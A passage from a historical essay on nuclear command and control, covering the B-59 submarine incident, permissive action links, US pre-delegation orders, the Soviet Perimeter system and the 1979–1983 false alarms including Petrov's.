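Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio-intercept team on B-59, said that Savitsky had ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another submarine in the brigade, gave the fullest account in a 2012 interview. He said Savitsky thought war had started and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo to be prepared. A signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down at once. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, and the submarine signaled to the Americans to stop their provocations.

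The popular story that Arkhipov prevented a nuclear war depends on this version, which is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Ketov was not on board. Orlov and two other officers who later gave similar accounts were on board, but none of them saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did see it, but he had reason to keep quiet because he regarded the publicity as an attempt to defame the Soviet armed forces. The commanders' 1962 report does not mention the incident. It is safer to conclude that a captain with a nuclear torpedo, out of contact and apparently under fire, came close to believing he was at war.

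If Ketov is right, the outcome depended partly on a blocked stairway and partly on the presence of a second senior officer, the brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard only one of the four submarines. American leaders knew nothing about the incident at the time. They had meant the charges as a safe way to communicate, and could not have known that they might help persuade a Soviet captain that his condition for using nuclear weapons had been met.

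### What a lock can and cannot do

Kennedy's technical response to the problem of control was the permissive action link, a coded lock on arming a weapon, which he ordered before the crisis. The dated titles in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* show that weapons in Europe came first. Kennedy's memorandum on locks for nuclear weapons in NATO dates from June 1962, and the project received the highest national priority in March 1963. A paper on a lock for the Minuteman missile followed in August 1963. In July 1964 the deputy secretary of defense wrote to Bundy about a modified plan for installing locks on various weapons systems. These are the dates of decisions and letters, and installing the locks took longer. The Jupiters in Turkey probably had none when Kennedy asked Nitze for a new instruction.

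A lock on a weapon is hard to combine with advance authority to fire it. Suppose the head of the Strategic Air Command may retaliate if he cannot reach anyone in Washington. If only the president has the code, the general cannot fire in the situation the authority was meant for. If the general has the code too, the lock does not restrain him, though it can still restrain everyone below him. Eisenhower had wanted to approve each lower-ranking commander who would hold the authority, but he could enforce this only through careful drafting and trust. A lock can enforce it physically if nobody below the ranks that hold the authority is given the codes.

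The commander may also die. By 1968 the American orders specified how the commanders with the most nuclear weapons would pass on their "personal authority" if they were unavailable. For locked weapons, each stand-in would have needed access to the codes, so adding stand-ins would have made retaliation more certain but the lock less strict. Similarly, if B-59's torpedo had been locked and Moscow had held the code, Savitsky could not have fired it by mistake, but in a real war he could have fired it only if Moscow was able to get the code to him.

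A lock also checks only whether someone has the code, not whether the country is under attack, and a coded lock on an AI system would have the same limitation. In January 1963 McNamara told other officials that a commander with advance authority might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that delegation was "not in the US interest" and that only the president should decide to launch in response to an apparent nuclear attack. The National Security Archive suggests that the Cuban crisis may have changed his mind, since the Air Force had blundered by test-firing an intercontinental missile during the crisis.

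Fourteen months later, despite his earlier objection, McNamara recommended renewing the delegation. The Joint Chiefs had briefed President Johnson on March 4, 1964, on a simplified version of the instructions, now code-named Furtherance. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that McNamara endorsed this version ten days later with a single observation, which the declassifiers deleted. Johnson approved it on March 26, on the understanding that it was "basically the same" as what Eisenhower had approved.

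According to notes from the March 4 meeting, if commanders could not reach the president, the vice president would be in charge, and if there was no vice president, "the power is in McNamara's hands". The vice presidency had been vacant since Johnson succeeded Kennedy, and by law the speaker of the House was next in line. Burr thinks that Johnson and his advisers had in mind the military chain of command, which went from the president to the secretary of defense. In an emergency, both the speaker and McNamara could have claimed the authority to give the order, and a general would have had to know which one to obey.

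### The meeting of October 14, 1968

Officials at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon exchanged papers about the Furtherance instructions from 1965 to 1967. On September 25, 1968, McNamara's successor, Clark Clifford, sent Johnson a memorandum recommending changes. They discussed it in the Cabinet Room on October 14, a day of meetings mostly about Vietnam and a possible halt to the bombing there.

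The record of the discussion, the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), takes up about a page. Clifford began by explaining that the instructions covered the release of nuclear weapons if the president "has been killed or cannot be found", and that their purpose was to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command. He then recommended three changes:

1. Under the old orders, an attack on the United States called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. The new ones would allow a response against one country and not the other, and would permit a limited response, because the attack might be small or accidental.
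2. Commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The existing plan called for nuclear ones.
3. Commanders would receive two documents where there had been one. Burr identifies the new one as a reference list of American nuclear agreements with foreign governments.

Walt Rostow, who had replaced Bundy as national security adviser, called it an essential change and said, "This was dangerous." General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that all the Chiefs and the commanders had been consulted and recommended approval, and the heads of the Air Force, the Marine Corps and the Navy each concurred. Johnson approved the changes the next day.

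Suppose a single Soviet missile, launched by accident, had destroyed Washington and killed the president. Before the first change, the orders called for a full attack on both the Soviet Union, whose leaders might have been trying to explain the mistake, and China, which had no part in the launch. Burr cites one estimate that the American war plan of the early 1960s would have killed 104 million people in China alone.

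Clifford's description is harsher than Bundy's summary from four years earlier, which named only the Soviet Union as the target for retaliation. The war plan that a commander would have carried out may explain the difference. The first version of the plan, from 1960, made no distinction between the Soviet Union and China. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, complained that this was unfair to China if it had done nothing to provoke an attack. A revised plan a few years later let the president hold back strikes on any particular country. But the Furtherance orders applied when there was no president to make that decision, and Burr infers that the 1964 version did not tell commanders to hold back strikes themselves.

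The second change mattered most for the case that had troubled Eisenhower, in which a conventional assault overwhelmed American forces and a general used nuclear weapons first. Burr calls the new rule an implicit policy of no first use. This seems a little too strong, because the rule limited what commanders could do when the president was dead or missing, and a living president could still have decided to use nuclear weapons first.

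Burr does not know why the revision came in the last months of Johnson's presidency, even though McNamara had argued for more flexible nuclear plans years earlier. It is also unclear which "plan" required a nuclear response to a conventional attack, or how large a "limited response" could be. It might have meant a few weapons or several hundred.

### Why the old orders lasted

The notes from the Cabinet Room meeting record no one defending the old orders. The military might have been expected to resist losing options, but it agreed unanimously to change the orders. So a powerful official's support was apparently not what had kept them in force.

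The orders had been reasonable, or at least consistent with official policy, when Eisenhower approved them. In 1959 American planners treated the Soviet Union and China as one bloc, the United States had far more nuclear weapons, and NATO expected to answer a major conventional attack with nuclear weapons almost automatically. By 1968 none of this was true. China and the Soviet Union had become open rivals, and the Soviet Union had built enough missiles to devastate the United States even after an American first strike. A full attack in reply to an accident would therefore have caused the destruction that the orders were meant to deter. NATO had moved away from the automatic nuclear response in 1967, and McNamara had advised both Kennedy and Johnson against using nuclear weapons first.

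Officials changed the war plan and the alliance's strategy as these assumptions failed, but they did not update the delegated orders to match. One reason is probably secrecy. Critics in Congress, the press and other parts of the government can object when an ordinary policy no longer makes sense, but few people knew enough about Furtherance to criticize it. Another reason is that the orders were meant for use after the president's death and nobody ever used them, so their flaws never caused the trouble that a bad rule for routine work soon causes.

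The 1964 review could have caught at least some of the problem, since the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing was already public and McNamara had his own doubts. But the reviewers seem to have asked whether the instructions were the same as before, and the answer reassured them. Listing the assumptions the instructions depended on and checking each one would have been more useful. Eisenhower's orders had no expiration date to force such a check.

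Even after everyone agreed that the old orders were dangerous, replacing them took weeks. The new orders could not take effect until the commanders had been briefed, on November 4, and the Joint Chiefs had set a date, which remains secret. Johnson's staff passed the papers to Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser. The available record does not show whether President Nixon kept or changed the new instructions, although Blair's research indicates that some form of pre-delegation lasted at least until the late 1980s.

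## 1974–1985: The Soviet Union builds Perimeter

Soviet leaders faced the same danger of decapitation as Eisenhower but took longer to address it. Podvig (2025) finds in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that in the 1960s they gave little thought to how they would command their missiles during a nuclear war. They assumed that a crisis would leave enough time to raise readiness, send orders and, if necessary, delegate the authority to launch.

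In the second half of that decade, rival missile designers fought over what the next generation of missiles should do, in a dispute that became known as the "small civil war". A government commission set up to settle it recommended that the Soviet Union plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. That required silos that could withstand nearby explosions and a way to get a launch order to them after the attack had wrecked much of the command system. The designers of the new command system required that an unauthorized launch be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

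### Why Soviet leaders feared decapitation

In a 1972 exercise, officers briefed Soviet leaders on the results of a hypothetical American attack that killed 80 million people and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industrial capacity. When someone asked Leonid Brezhnev, the general secretary, to push a button, he trembled and asked the defense minister whether this was definitely an exercise. A general who was there told the story to American interviewers, and *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) repeats it.

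*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes an interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the Soviet Union's land-based missiles. He said that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was able and willing to strike first. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear for themselves in particular, because published accounts of a 1980 presidential directive suggested that American forces would target them and their command centers early in a war.

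The fear increased when the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983. Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which draws mainly on a book by the journalist David Hoffman, gives their flight time to Moscow as six minutes. Vitalii Kataev, who worked on defense for the Communist Party's Central Committee, thought the leadership in Moscow was the Pershings' only possible target, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. His department organized night shifts so that somebody was always on duty.

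It is less clear that Soviet leaders thought an attack was coming soon. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* reports that in 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, called detecting preparations for a nuclear strike the agency's main objective. General Gelii Batenin told Hines and colleagues that he could not remember a tenser time in the General Staff since 1962. But his former chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, said nobody there considered war imminent. In any case, Perimeter cannot have begun as a response to the Pershings, because work on it started nine years before they arrived.

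### Four dates for one system

By the mid-1970s Moscow could launch missiles by remote control through a command network called Signal-M. Korobushin said that a decision took 13 seconds to reach every launch site in the country. However, the network might not survive an attack, and the officers receiving its orders were not fully dependable. During exercises, many of them tried to call headquarters to confirm a launch order, which was sensible but would be impossible if headquarters had been destroyed.

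Command rockets dealt with both problems. A command rocket carries a radio transmitter. In flight, it broadcasts launch orders to the missiles below, which can then fire without their crews.

The dates for Perimeter vary because they refer to different stages. Beudot puts the start of development in 1974. Korobushin said that "in 1977 we developed" a system for ordering launches, which he compared to the American airborne command posts. He probably meant the design or an early version, since the full test didn't take place until November 1984. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) puts the start of operation at about 1984, while Beudot says the system entered service in 1985. Most likely, development began in 1974, a working design existed by the late 1970s, and the system was fully tested in 1984 and on regular duty from 1985.

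Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described the test using interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and with American officials who confirmed key details. On November 13, 1984, the General Staff sent an activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. One SS-18 then flew from its silo to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both missiles, which took off 40 minutes apart, and at first considered the test unremarkable.

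The test showed that a command rocket could launch a distant missile, but not how well the sensors would recognize a nuclear attack, because it included no nuclear explosion.

### From activation to launch

The table combines the accounts of Podvig, Blair and Beudot. The fourth step is the one they disagree about.

| Step | What happens | Person or machine |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | In a crisis, top leaders unlock the launch system and give a reserve command post conditional authority | People |
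| Detection | Sensors register the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure from nuclear explosions on home soil | Machine |
| Contact check | Equipment registers a loss of contact with the political leaders and the General Staff | Machine, perhaps with the crew also checking |
| Launch decision | A duty crew in a bunker sends the launch order or declines to | People, in most accounts |
| Broadcast | Command rockets take off and transmit orders for about 30 minutes | Machine |
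| Retaliation | Surviving missiles launch without action by their own crews | Machine |

In peacetime the missile forces are physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. If the early-warning system reports an attack, a duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call, which probably has to include the general secretary (now the president), the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send what Podvig calls a preliminary command. This first step makes a launch possible without ordering one, so leaders can take it on weaker evidence than they would want for a launch.

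If the leaders survive, they wait for confirmation, normally a nuclear explosion on their territory, and then decide whether to retaliate. They can use the command rockets themselves if other channels fail. The reserve command post takes over only when both the detection and contact conditions are met.

Perimeter is a form of pre-delegation that also relies on machinery, and Blair compared it to the American arrangements. The main difference is that Eisenhower's commanders held their authority every day, whereas the Soviet crew received it only after leaders activated the system.

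### How much was automatic

Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces who helped design Perimeter, called its duty crew a "last layer of sanity". He thought they might refuse to launch, since there would be little point if half the world was already in ruins. Hoffman, who interviewed him, was less hopeful. Beudot reports that Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button after completing its short checklist. In Hoffman's account on Daily Kos (2009), there were three or four duty officers.

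Yarynich also spoke at length with Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about Perimeter for *Wired* in 2009. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarized Thompson's article as describing a single man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. Podvig's description of the procedure relies heavily on a book by Yarynich. All three writers say that a person made the final decision, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because much of it goes back to Yarynich.

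Blair's account gives people a much smaller role. He wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic, including forming the launch order once the devices registered explosions and a loss of contact. He and Yarynich may be describing the same bunker. A crew that must turn a key can always refuse, but the people who trained them might have considered turning it a mechanical procedure and treated any refusal as a malfunction.

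In December 1992 Korobushin told Hines that a system called the Dead Hand was in place. He said that light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger it, and that nobody needed to push a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin answered that the system was off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

Nine months later Hines interviewed Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer who said that he and his staff had designed this automatic trigger. Hines and colleagues published his account as well. Surikov said that the head of his institute and the party secretary for military industry both approved the design, but that Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. The rejection apparently came after Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984. According to Surikov, the trigger "was never realized".

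Surikov is the more believable of the two, since he had little reason to invent the rejection of his own work. General Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's adviser on doctrine, also said that the Soviet Union explored automatic systems and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. The best evidence is a 1985 document in which Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which leaders would activate in a crisis. *Dr. Strangelove Meets Reality* (Podvig, 2006) published the passage. Belyakov would hardly have complained about this if the Soviet Union had just put such a system into service.

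It is unclear why Korobushin described the trigger as working. He may have confused the rejected trigger with the real command rockets, and the record of his interview comes from notes, not a recording. He may also have wanted an American visitor to believe the trigger worked. Burr and Savranskaya report that several other interviewees also said the trigger was in service but reserved for crises, so whether it was ever in service is not completely settled. Podvig concludes that the system never operated in an automatic mode, but says it is unknown how much freedom the crew had to decide.

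### The argument that Perimeter lets leaders wait

Yarynich and Thompson presented Perimeter as a restraint on Soviet leaders. Suppose a general secretary hears that missiles may be on their way. If he waits and the warning is true, he may die before he can retaliate, so his generals will press him to launch. But if he knows that a surviving crew can retaliate for him, he can activate Perimeter and wait to see whether anything explodes, and the crew will not launch if the warning is false.

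A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the leader considers a mistaken launch exactly as bad as failing to answer a real attack. Let p be the probability that the warning is real, and q the probability that retaliation will still happen if he waits. By launching at once, he avoids a failure to retaliate with probability p(1 − q), but starts a war by mistake with probability 1 − p. Launching at once is better only if p exceeds 1/(2 − q). If q is 0, he should launch as soon as the warning is more likely true than false. If q is 0.9, he should wait unless he is more than about 91 percent sure the warning is real.

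Most leaders would presumably consider a mistaken launch much worse than a failure to retaliate, which would make them more willing to wait in either case. But a higher q still favors waiting. The leader's choice depends on his own estimate of q, so a reliable system that he does not trust will not help.

Barrett writes in the RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that Soviet generals may have been the most important audience for Perimeter, because the system could persuade them to accept a slower option than a preemptive attack or launch on warning.

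### Trust, late activation and limited attacks

The evidence that Soviet leaders had this confidence is poor. Surikov told Hines that the truly knowledgeable leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively, and so preferred to strike first in a crisis. Podvig disagrees about the preference for striking first. He cites a Soviet document in which planners expected only about 15 percent of their mobile launchers to survive but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Even so, the Soviet Union spent heavily in the early 1980s on the ability to launch during an attack, which suggests that its planners were not fully satisfied with the prospect of retaliating afterward.

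Political leaders may not have known enough to trust or distrust the system. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), Danilevich says that after the 1972 exercise the leaders "never really asked what we were doing". Brezhnev had a massive stroke in 1976, and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country during the 1984 test, was bedridden for most of his time in office. A sick leader who first heard about Perimeter during an alarm would have been hard to reassure.

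A more basic weakness is that Perimeter does nothing until leaders activate it. A surprise attack that destroyed Moscow before the conference call ended would leave the missiles locked, and six minutes is very little time to find three officials, explain the situation and get them to agree. Perimeter therefore protects best against a decapitation strike that leaders already expect.

They could activate it early in a crisis, or leave it on, but that would give something other than an attack more time to satisfy its conditions. Barrett considers meteorites, which explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least 20 kilotons of TNT about once a year. If they fall at random over the Earth, one would explode within 100 kilometers of Moscow about once in 16,000 years. The explosion would also have to coincide with a loss of contact while the system was on.

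A single nuclear bomb in Moscow is much more worrying, because it could set off the sensors and cut the communications at the same moment. Requiring both kinds of evidence would then give little protection. Barrett imagines terrorists setting off such a bomb during a crisis with the United States. The officer in the bunker feels the blast and his console shows that the conditions for a launch are met, but he cannot find out who was responsible. He would see the same thing if China had attacked. The system could then send missiles at a country that had done nothing, as the American orders before 1968 could have.

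A limited attack creates a similar problem even if the crew identifies the attacker correctly. Suppose the United States hit a few command centers near Moscow with nuclear weapons and stopped there. The Soviet leaders might survive in a shelter without working communications, and they might want to hold back. Podvig thinks they could have chosen not to retaliate even after a nuclear explosion if it appeared accidental. The crew would know only that explosions had occurred and that nobody was answering. Korobushin described the response as a launch of all remaining missiles, which would turn a limited attack into a general war while the leaders with the authority to stop it were still alive. If contact returned ten minutes later, it would be too late for them to prevent the launch.

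Keeping the leaders in contact might not have prevented this. General Makhmut Gareev told Hines that if even one or two warning radars had been struck, the Soviet military would very likely have assumed a general attack and launched a massive strike. But a leader who can still communicate can receive a message from Washington, ask his own forces what they see, and change his mind.

Perimeter could therefore make a false alarm less dangerous if leaders had activated it in time and trusted it. It could also make a small nuclear attack more dangerous, a risk the designers' argument does not cover.

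### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

Belyakov's 1985 document proposed notifying the adversary when leaders activated the automatic system, which shows he understood that a secret threat cannot deter. Such a warning might have discouraged a decapitation strike. It would also have revealed to the United States that Soviet leaders thought war was close.

The Soviet government never explained even the basic principles of its procedures to the United States. Podvig doubts that an explanation would have convinced American officials, because they were already skeptical of the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Secrecy also made it harder to target the bunker and the rockets. If the main purpose was to calm Soviet generals, the Americans did not need to know. But an American planner who had never heard of Perimeter could still believe that killing the Soviet leadership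 would prevent retaliation.

Blair described Perimeter in *The New York Times* in 1993, but many people in Washington still did not know about it or did not want to believe in it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson told former CIA director James Woolsey about the system, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

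### Perimeter today

Russia probably still has the system, but there is little evidence about its condition. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernize it and keep it on combat alert. He later reported that its radio stations near Moscow had become vulnerable, and that a new command post at Kosvinsky, in the Ural Mountains, had restored Russia's confidence that it could retaliate. This may be why some accounts put the bunker near Moscow and others in the Urals. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News that Perimeter was still in place, though on lower alert.

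The most direct later statement came from General Viktor Yesin, chief of the main staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces from 1994 to 1996. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a news agency's report of his November 2018 interview, under a headline announcing that Perimeter "has been modernized". Yesin was well placed to know, but he had left that post more than 20 years earlier. In the same interview he warned that Russia might adopt preemptive strikes if American missiles returned to Europe, so he also had a reason to make Russian forces sound formidable. Russian public threats that mention Perimeter are even weaker evidence that it works.

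In 2025 Podvig judged that Russian command procedures probably still followed the Soviet pattern, because the geography that had shaped them was the same, though he allowed that some details might have changed. Russian doctrine now openly mentions launching on data about an incoming attack. It is not publicly known whether the crew in the bunker has more or less freedom to refuse than it had in 1985.

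## 1979–1995: False alarms and what each retaliation rule would have done

The designers of Perimeter wanted Soviet leaders to be able to wait for proof of an attack, whereas American planners had been making it possible for a president to launch without that proof. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, told Eisenhower that sensors that detected Soviet missile launches would leave time to fire American missiles before Soviet warheads destroyed them. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) traces this idea over the next 20 years.

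Launch on warning needed early detection and missiles that could launch quickly. From the early 1960s, a radar network gave about 15 minutes of warning. The first Minuteman missiles went into silos in Montana during the Cuban crisis, and the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that all 20 could launch within 30 seconds once they were on normal alert. Infrared satellites extended the warning to 25 or 30 minutes in the early 1970s. Blair, then a Minuteman launch officer, recalled that the whole force was already geared to launching on warning. But the American war plan had no specialized option for it until October 1, 1979. The option was called "launch under attack", which the Joint Chiefs came to define as a launch after warning and before the first impact.

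Critics feared that a faulty warning would lead someone to fire missiles that could not be recalled. In July 1960 National Security Council planners questioned whether the United States should ever launch missiles solely on a warning system's information. They preferred a network of alarms that would detect actual nuclear explosions. That October a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). McNamara reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary of defense, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles instead. A Pentagon panel concluded in 1970 that perhaps no president could be sure an attack was under way until nuclear weapons had exploded.

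Some supporters, such as the State Department intelligence analyst Frank Perez, valued the option because it could deter an attack on the silos, not because they expected a president to use it. In 1975 President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational" to Moscow on this subject. But the option could deter an attack only if a president might use it, which created the risk that he would use it by mistake.

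The first serious false alarm came two days after the option entered the war plan. At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report a submarine missile launch off Oregon. A radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

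### How many alarms there were

When sensors detected something that might be a missile, duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference. The posts were NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and a backup center in Maryland. If the threat still looked possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and could order steps to protect U.S. forces. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president.

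Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted these conferences in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine ones and 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine ones and 69 about possible threats. Possible threats averaged about two a week over the 18 months. Only four led to a threat assessment conference, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

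One of the four conferences concerned a real launch. In March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one looked threatening. The other three conferences concerned the October alarm and the alarms of November 9, 1979, and June 3, 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, lists a fifth conference on June 6, 1980. That is probably a mistake, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, records that staff kept the alarm from reaching that level.

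The senators' totals leave out false messages from faulty computers and communications equipment. NORAD guessed that these happened two or three times a year, but before June 1980 it kept no records of them.

### November 9, 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On November 9, 1979, displays at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and some of the simulation had reached the live warning system. NORAD's commander later said he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error, and that his staff could not reproduce it.

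Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses how realistic the display was. It showed an attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, the pattern American officers expected in a Soviet first strike, so they had to look elsewhere for signs that it was false.

Command posts outside NORAD received some satellite and radar data directly, without going through NORAD's computers. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained this to President Carter in a memo that Odom (1979) passed on to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. This let officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon notice within 60 seconds that the data did not fit. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200. A threat assessment conference judged the warning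 false in less than six minutes. An Air Force history entry, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes, with test data coming through for three of them.

By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Kimball (2019), who writes on arms control, says that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no commander had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but his message was secret and Carter could easily check the claim, so Brown's account is more likely to be right.

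The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the alarm in the press and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Brezhnev had reason to worry. He wrote in a draft memo to the secretary of state, which he may never have sent, that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

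NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but had not received the money. After the alarm, it got a separate $16 million test facility.

### June 1980: random numbers and fixed procedures

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages to test the lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s. On May 28 the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup center's showed 9,000. Officers took no alert action, and NORAD began to investigate.

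*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the longer alarm of June 3 minute by minute from records that do not always agree. At about 2:26 a.m. the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine missiles, and seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. A few minutes later the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display showed nothing until 12 minutes into the alarm, when 200 submarine missiles appeared, followed by 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already hit the United States.

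Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognized the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers changed in ways that made no military sense, and different posts' screens showed different attacks. NORAD, whose screens got their data by another route and showed no missiles, also told the other posts that nothing was coming.

Yet the alarm lasted more than half an hour. Fourteen minutes after it began, the Pentagon duty officer convened a missile display conference, and ten minutes later he raised it to a threat assessment conference. According to the senators, he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, since everyone was already convinced that the data were wrong. The threat assessment conference also triggered its own procedures, including the takeoff of the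 Pacific Command's airborne command post, which stayed up for several hours.

On June 6 NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. NORAD had added software to catch the error, but the software missed it. The Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, even though it had seen the same failure three days earlier. NORAD rejected the warning in about four minutes, but the crews' alert lasted 17 minutes, according to Brown's report to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980).

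The Strategic Air Command's duty officer had followed his instructions, which were to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. The reasoning was that bombers on the ground needed every available minute to escape, and that starting their engines did not commit anyone to further action. After June, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting them. NORAD also changed the format of its test messages and installed a display that let it see, for the first time, what it was sending.

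These changes made false alerts less likely but would have slowed the response to a real attack somewhat. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the officers could have handled an attack that began with stray data in the warning system.

GAO later reported that false events had continued after the fixes. The chip also may not explain everything, because NORAD could not make it fail again in later tests, and changing zeros to 2s cannot produce 9,000.

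In the best-known account from these months, Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to strike back, and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. The hour matches the June alarm, but Gates blamed a military exercise tape, which matches the November one. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and one of them may have merged the two alarms.

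### September 26, 1983: Petrov and the five missiles

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) repeats the popular version of the next incident, in which a satellite system mistakenly reported American missiles and only one officer's doubts stopped the Soviet Union from launching its own.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new group of satellites. He spent most of his time improving the warning system's software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and the system had gone into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Shortly after midnight, the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more.

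Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that at the moment of the alarm, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the sun. They think high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, which registered it as missile exhaust. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out such light, but near the autumn equinox the clouds could still reflect it toward the satellite. This explanation is a guess, though the next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite that saw the missile fields from a different angle.

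Petrov reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellites. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* notes that the more reliable ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Petrov's reasoning, that a real attack would involve far more missiles, suited launches from Montana, which the Soviet Union expected to number in the hundreds. It would have worked poorly for a decapitation strike on Moscow, which might have needed only a few missiles. If the sunlight had registered as 500 launches, the same reasoning would have favored believing the alarm.

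Some specialists doubt that Petrov prevented a war, because the alarm would have had to pass several more checks before a launch. The computer probably sent it up automatically from his bunker, the lowest level, and officers at the warning army's headquarters, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff could each have rejected it. If they had all accepted it, the procedure called for the leaders to issue the preliminary command and then wait for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. There was no explosion, so there would have been no launch.

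This argument is persuasive, but it assumes that frightened leaders would have followed the procedure. Nobody knows what they would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. He made a good decision under pressure, and he believed investigators later tried to make him a scapegoat.

### VRYAN and Able Archer

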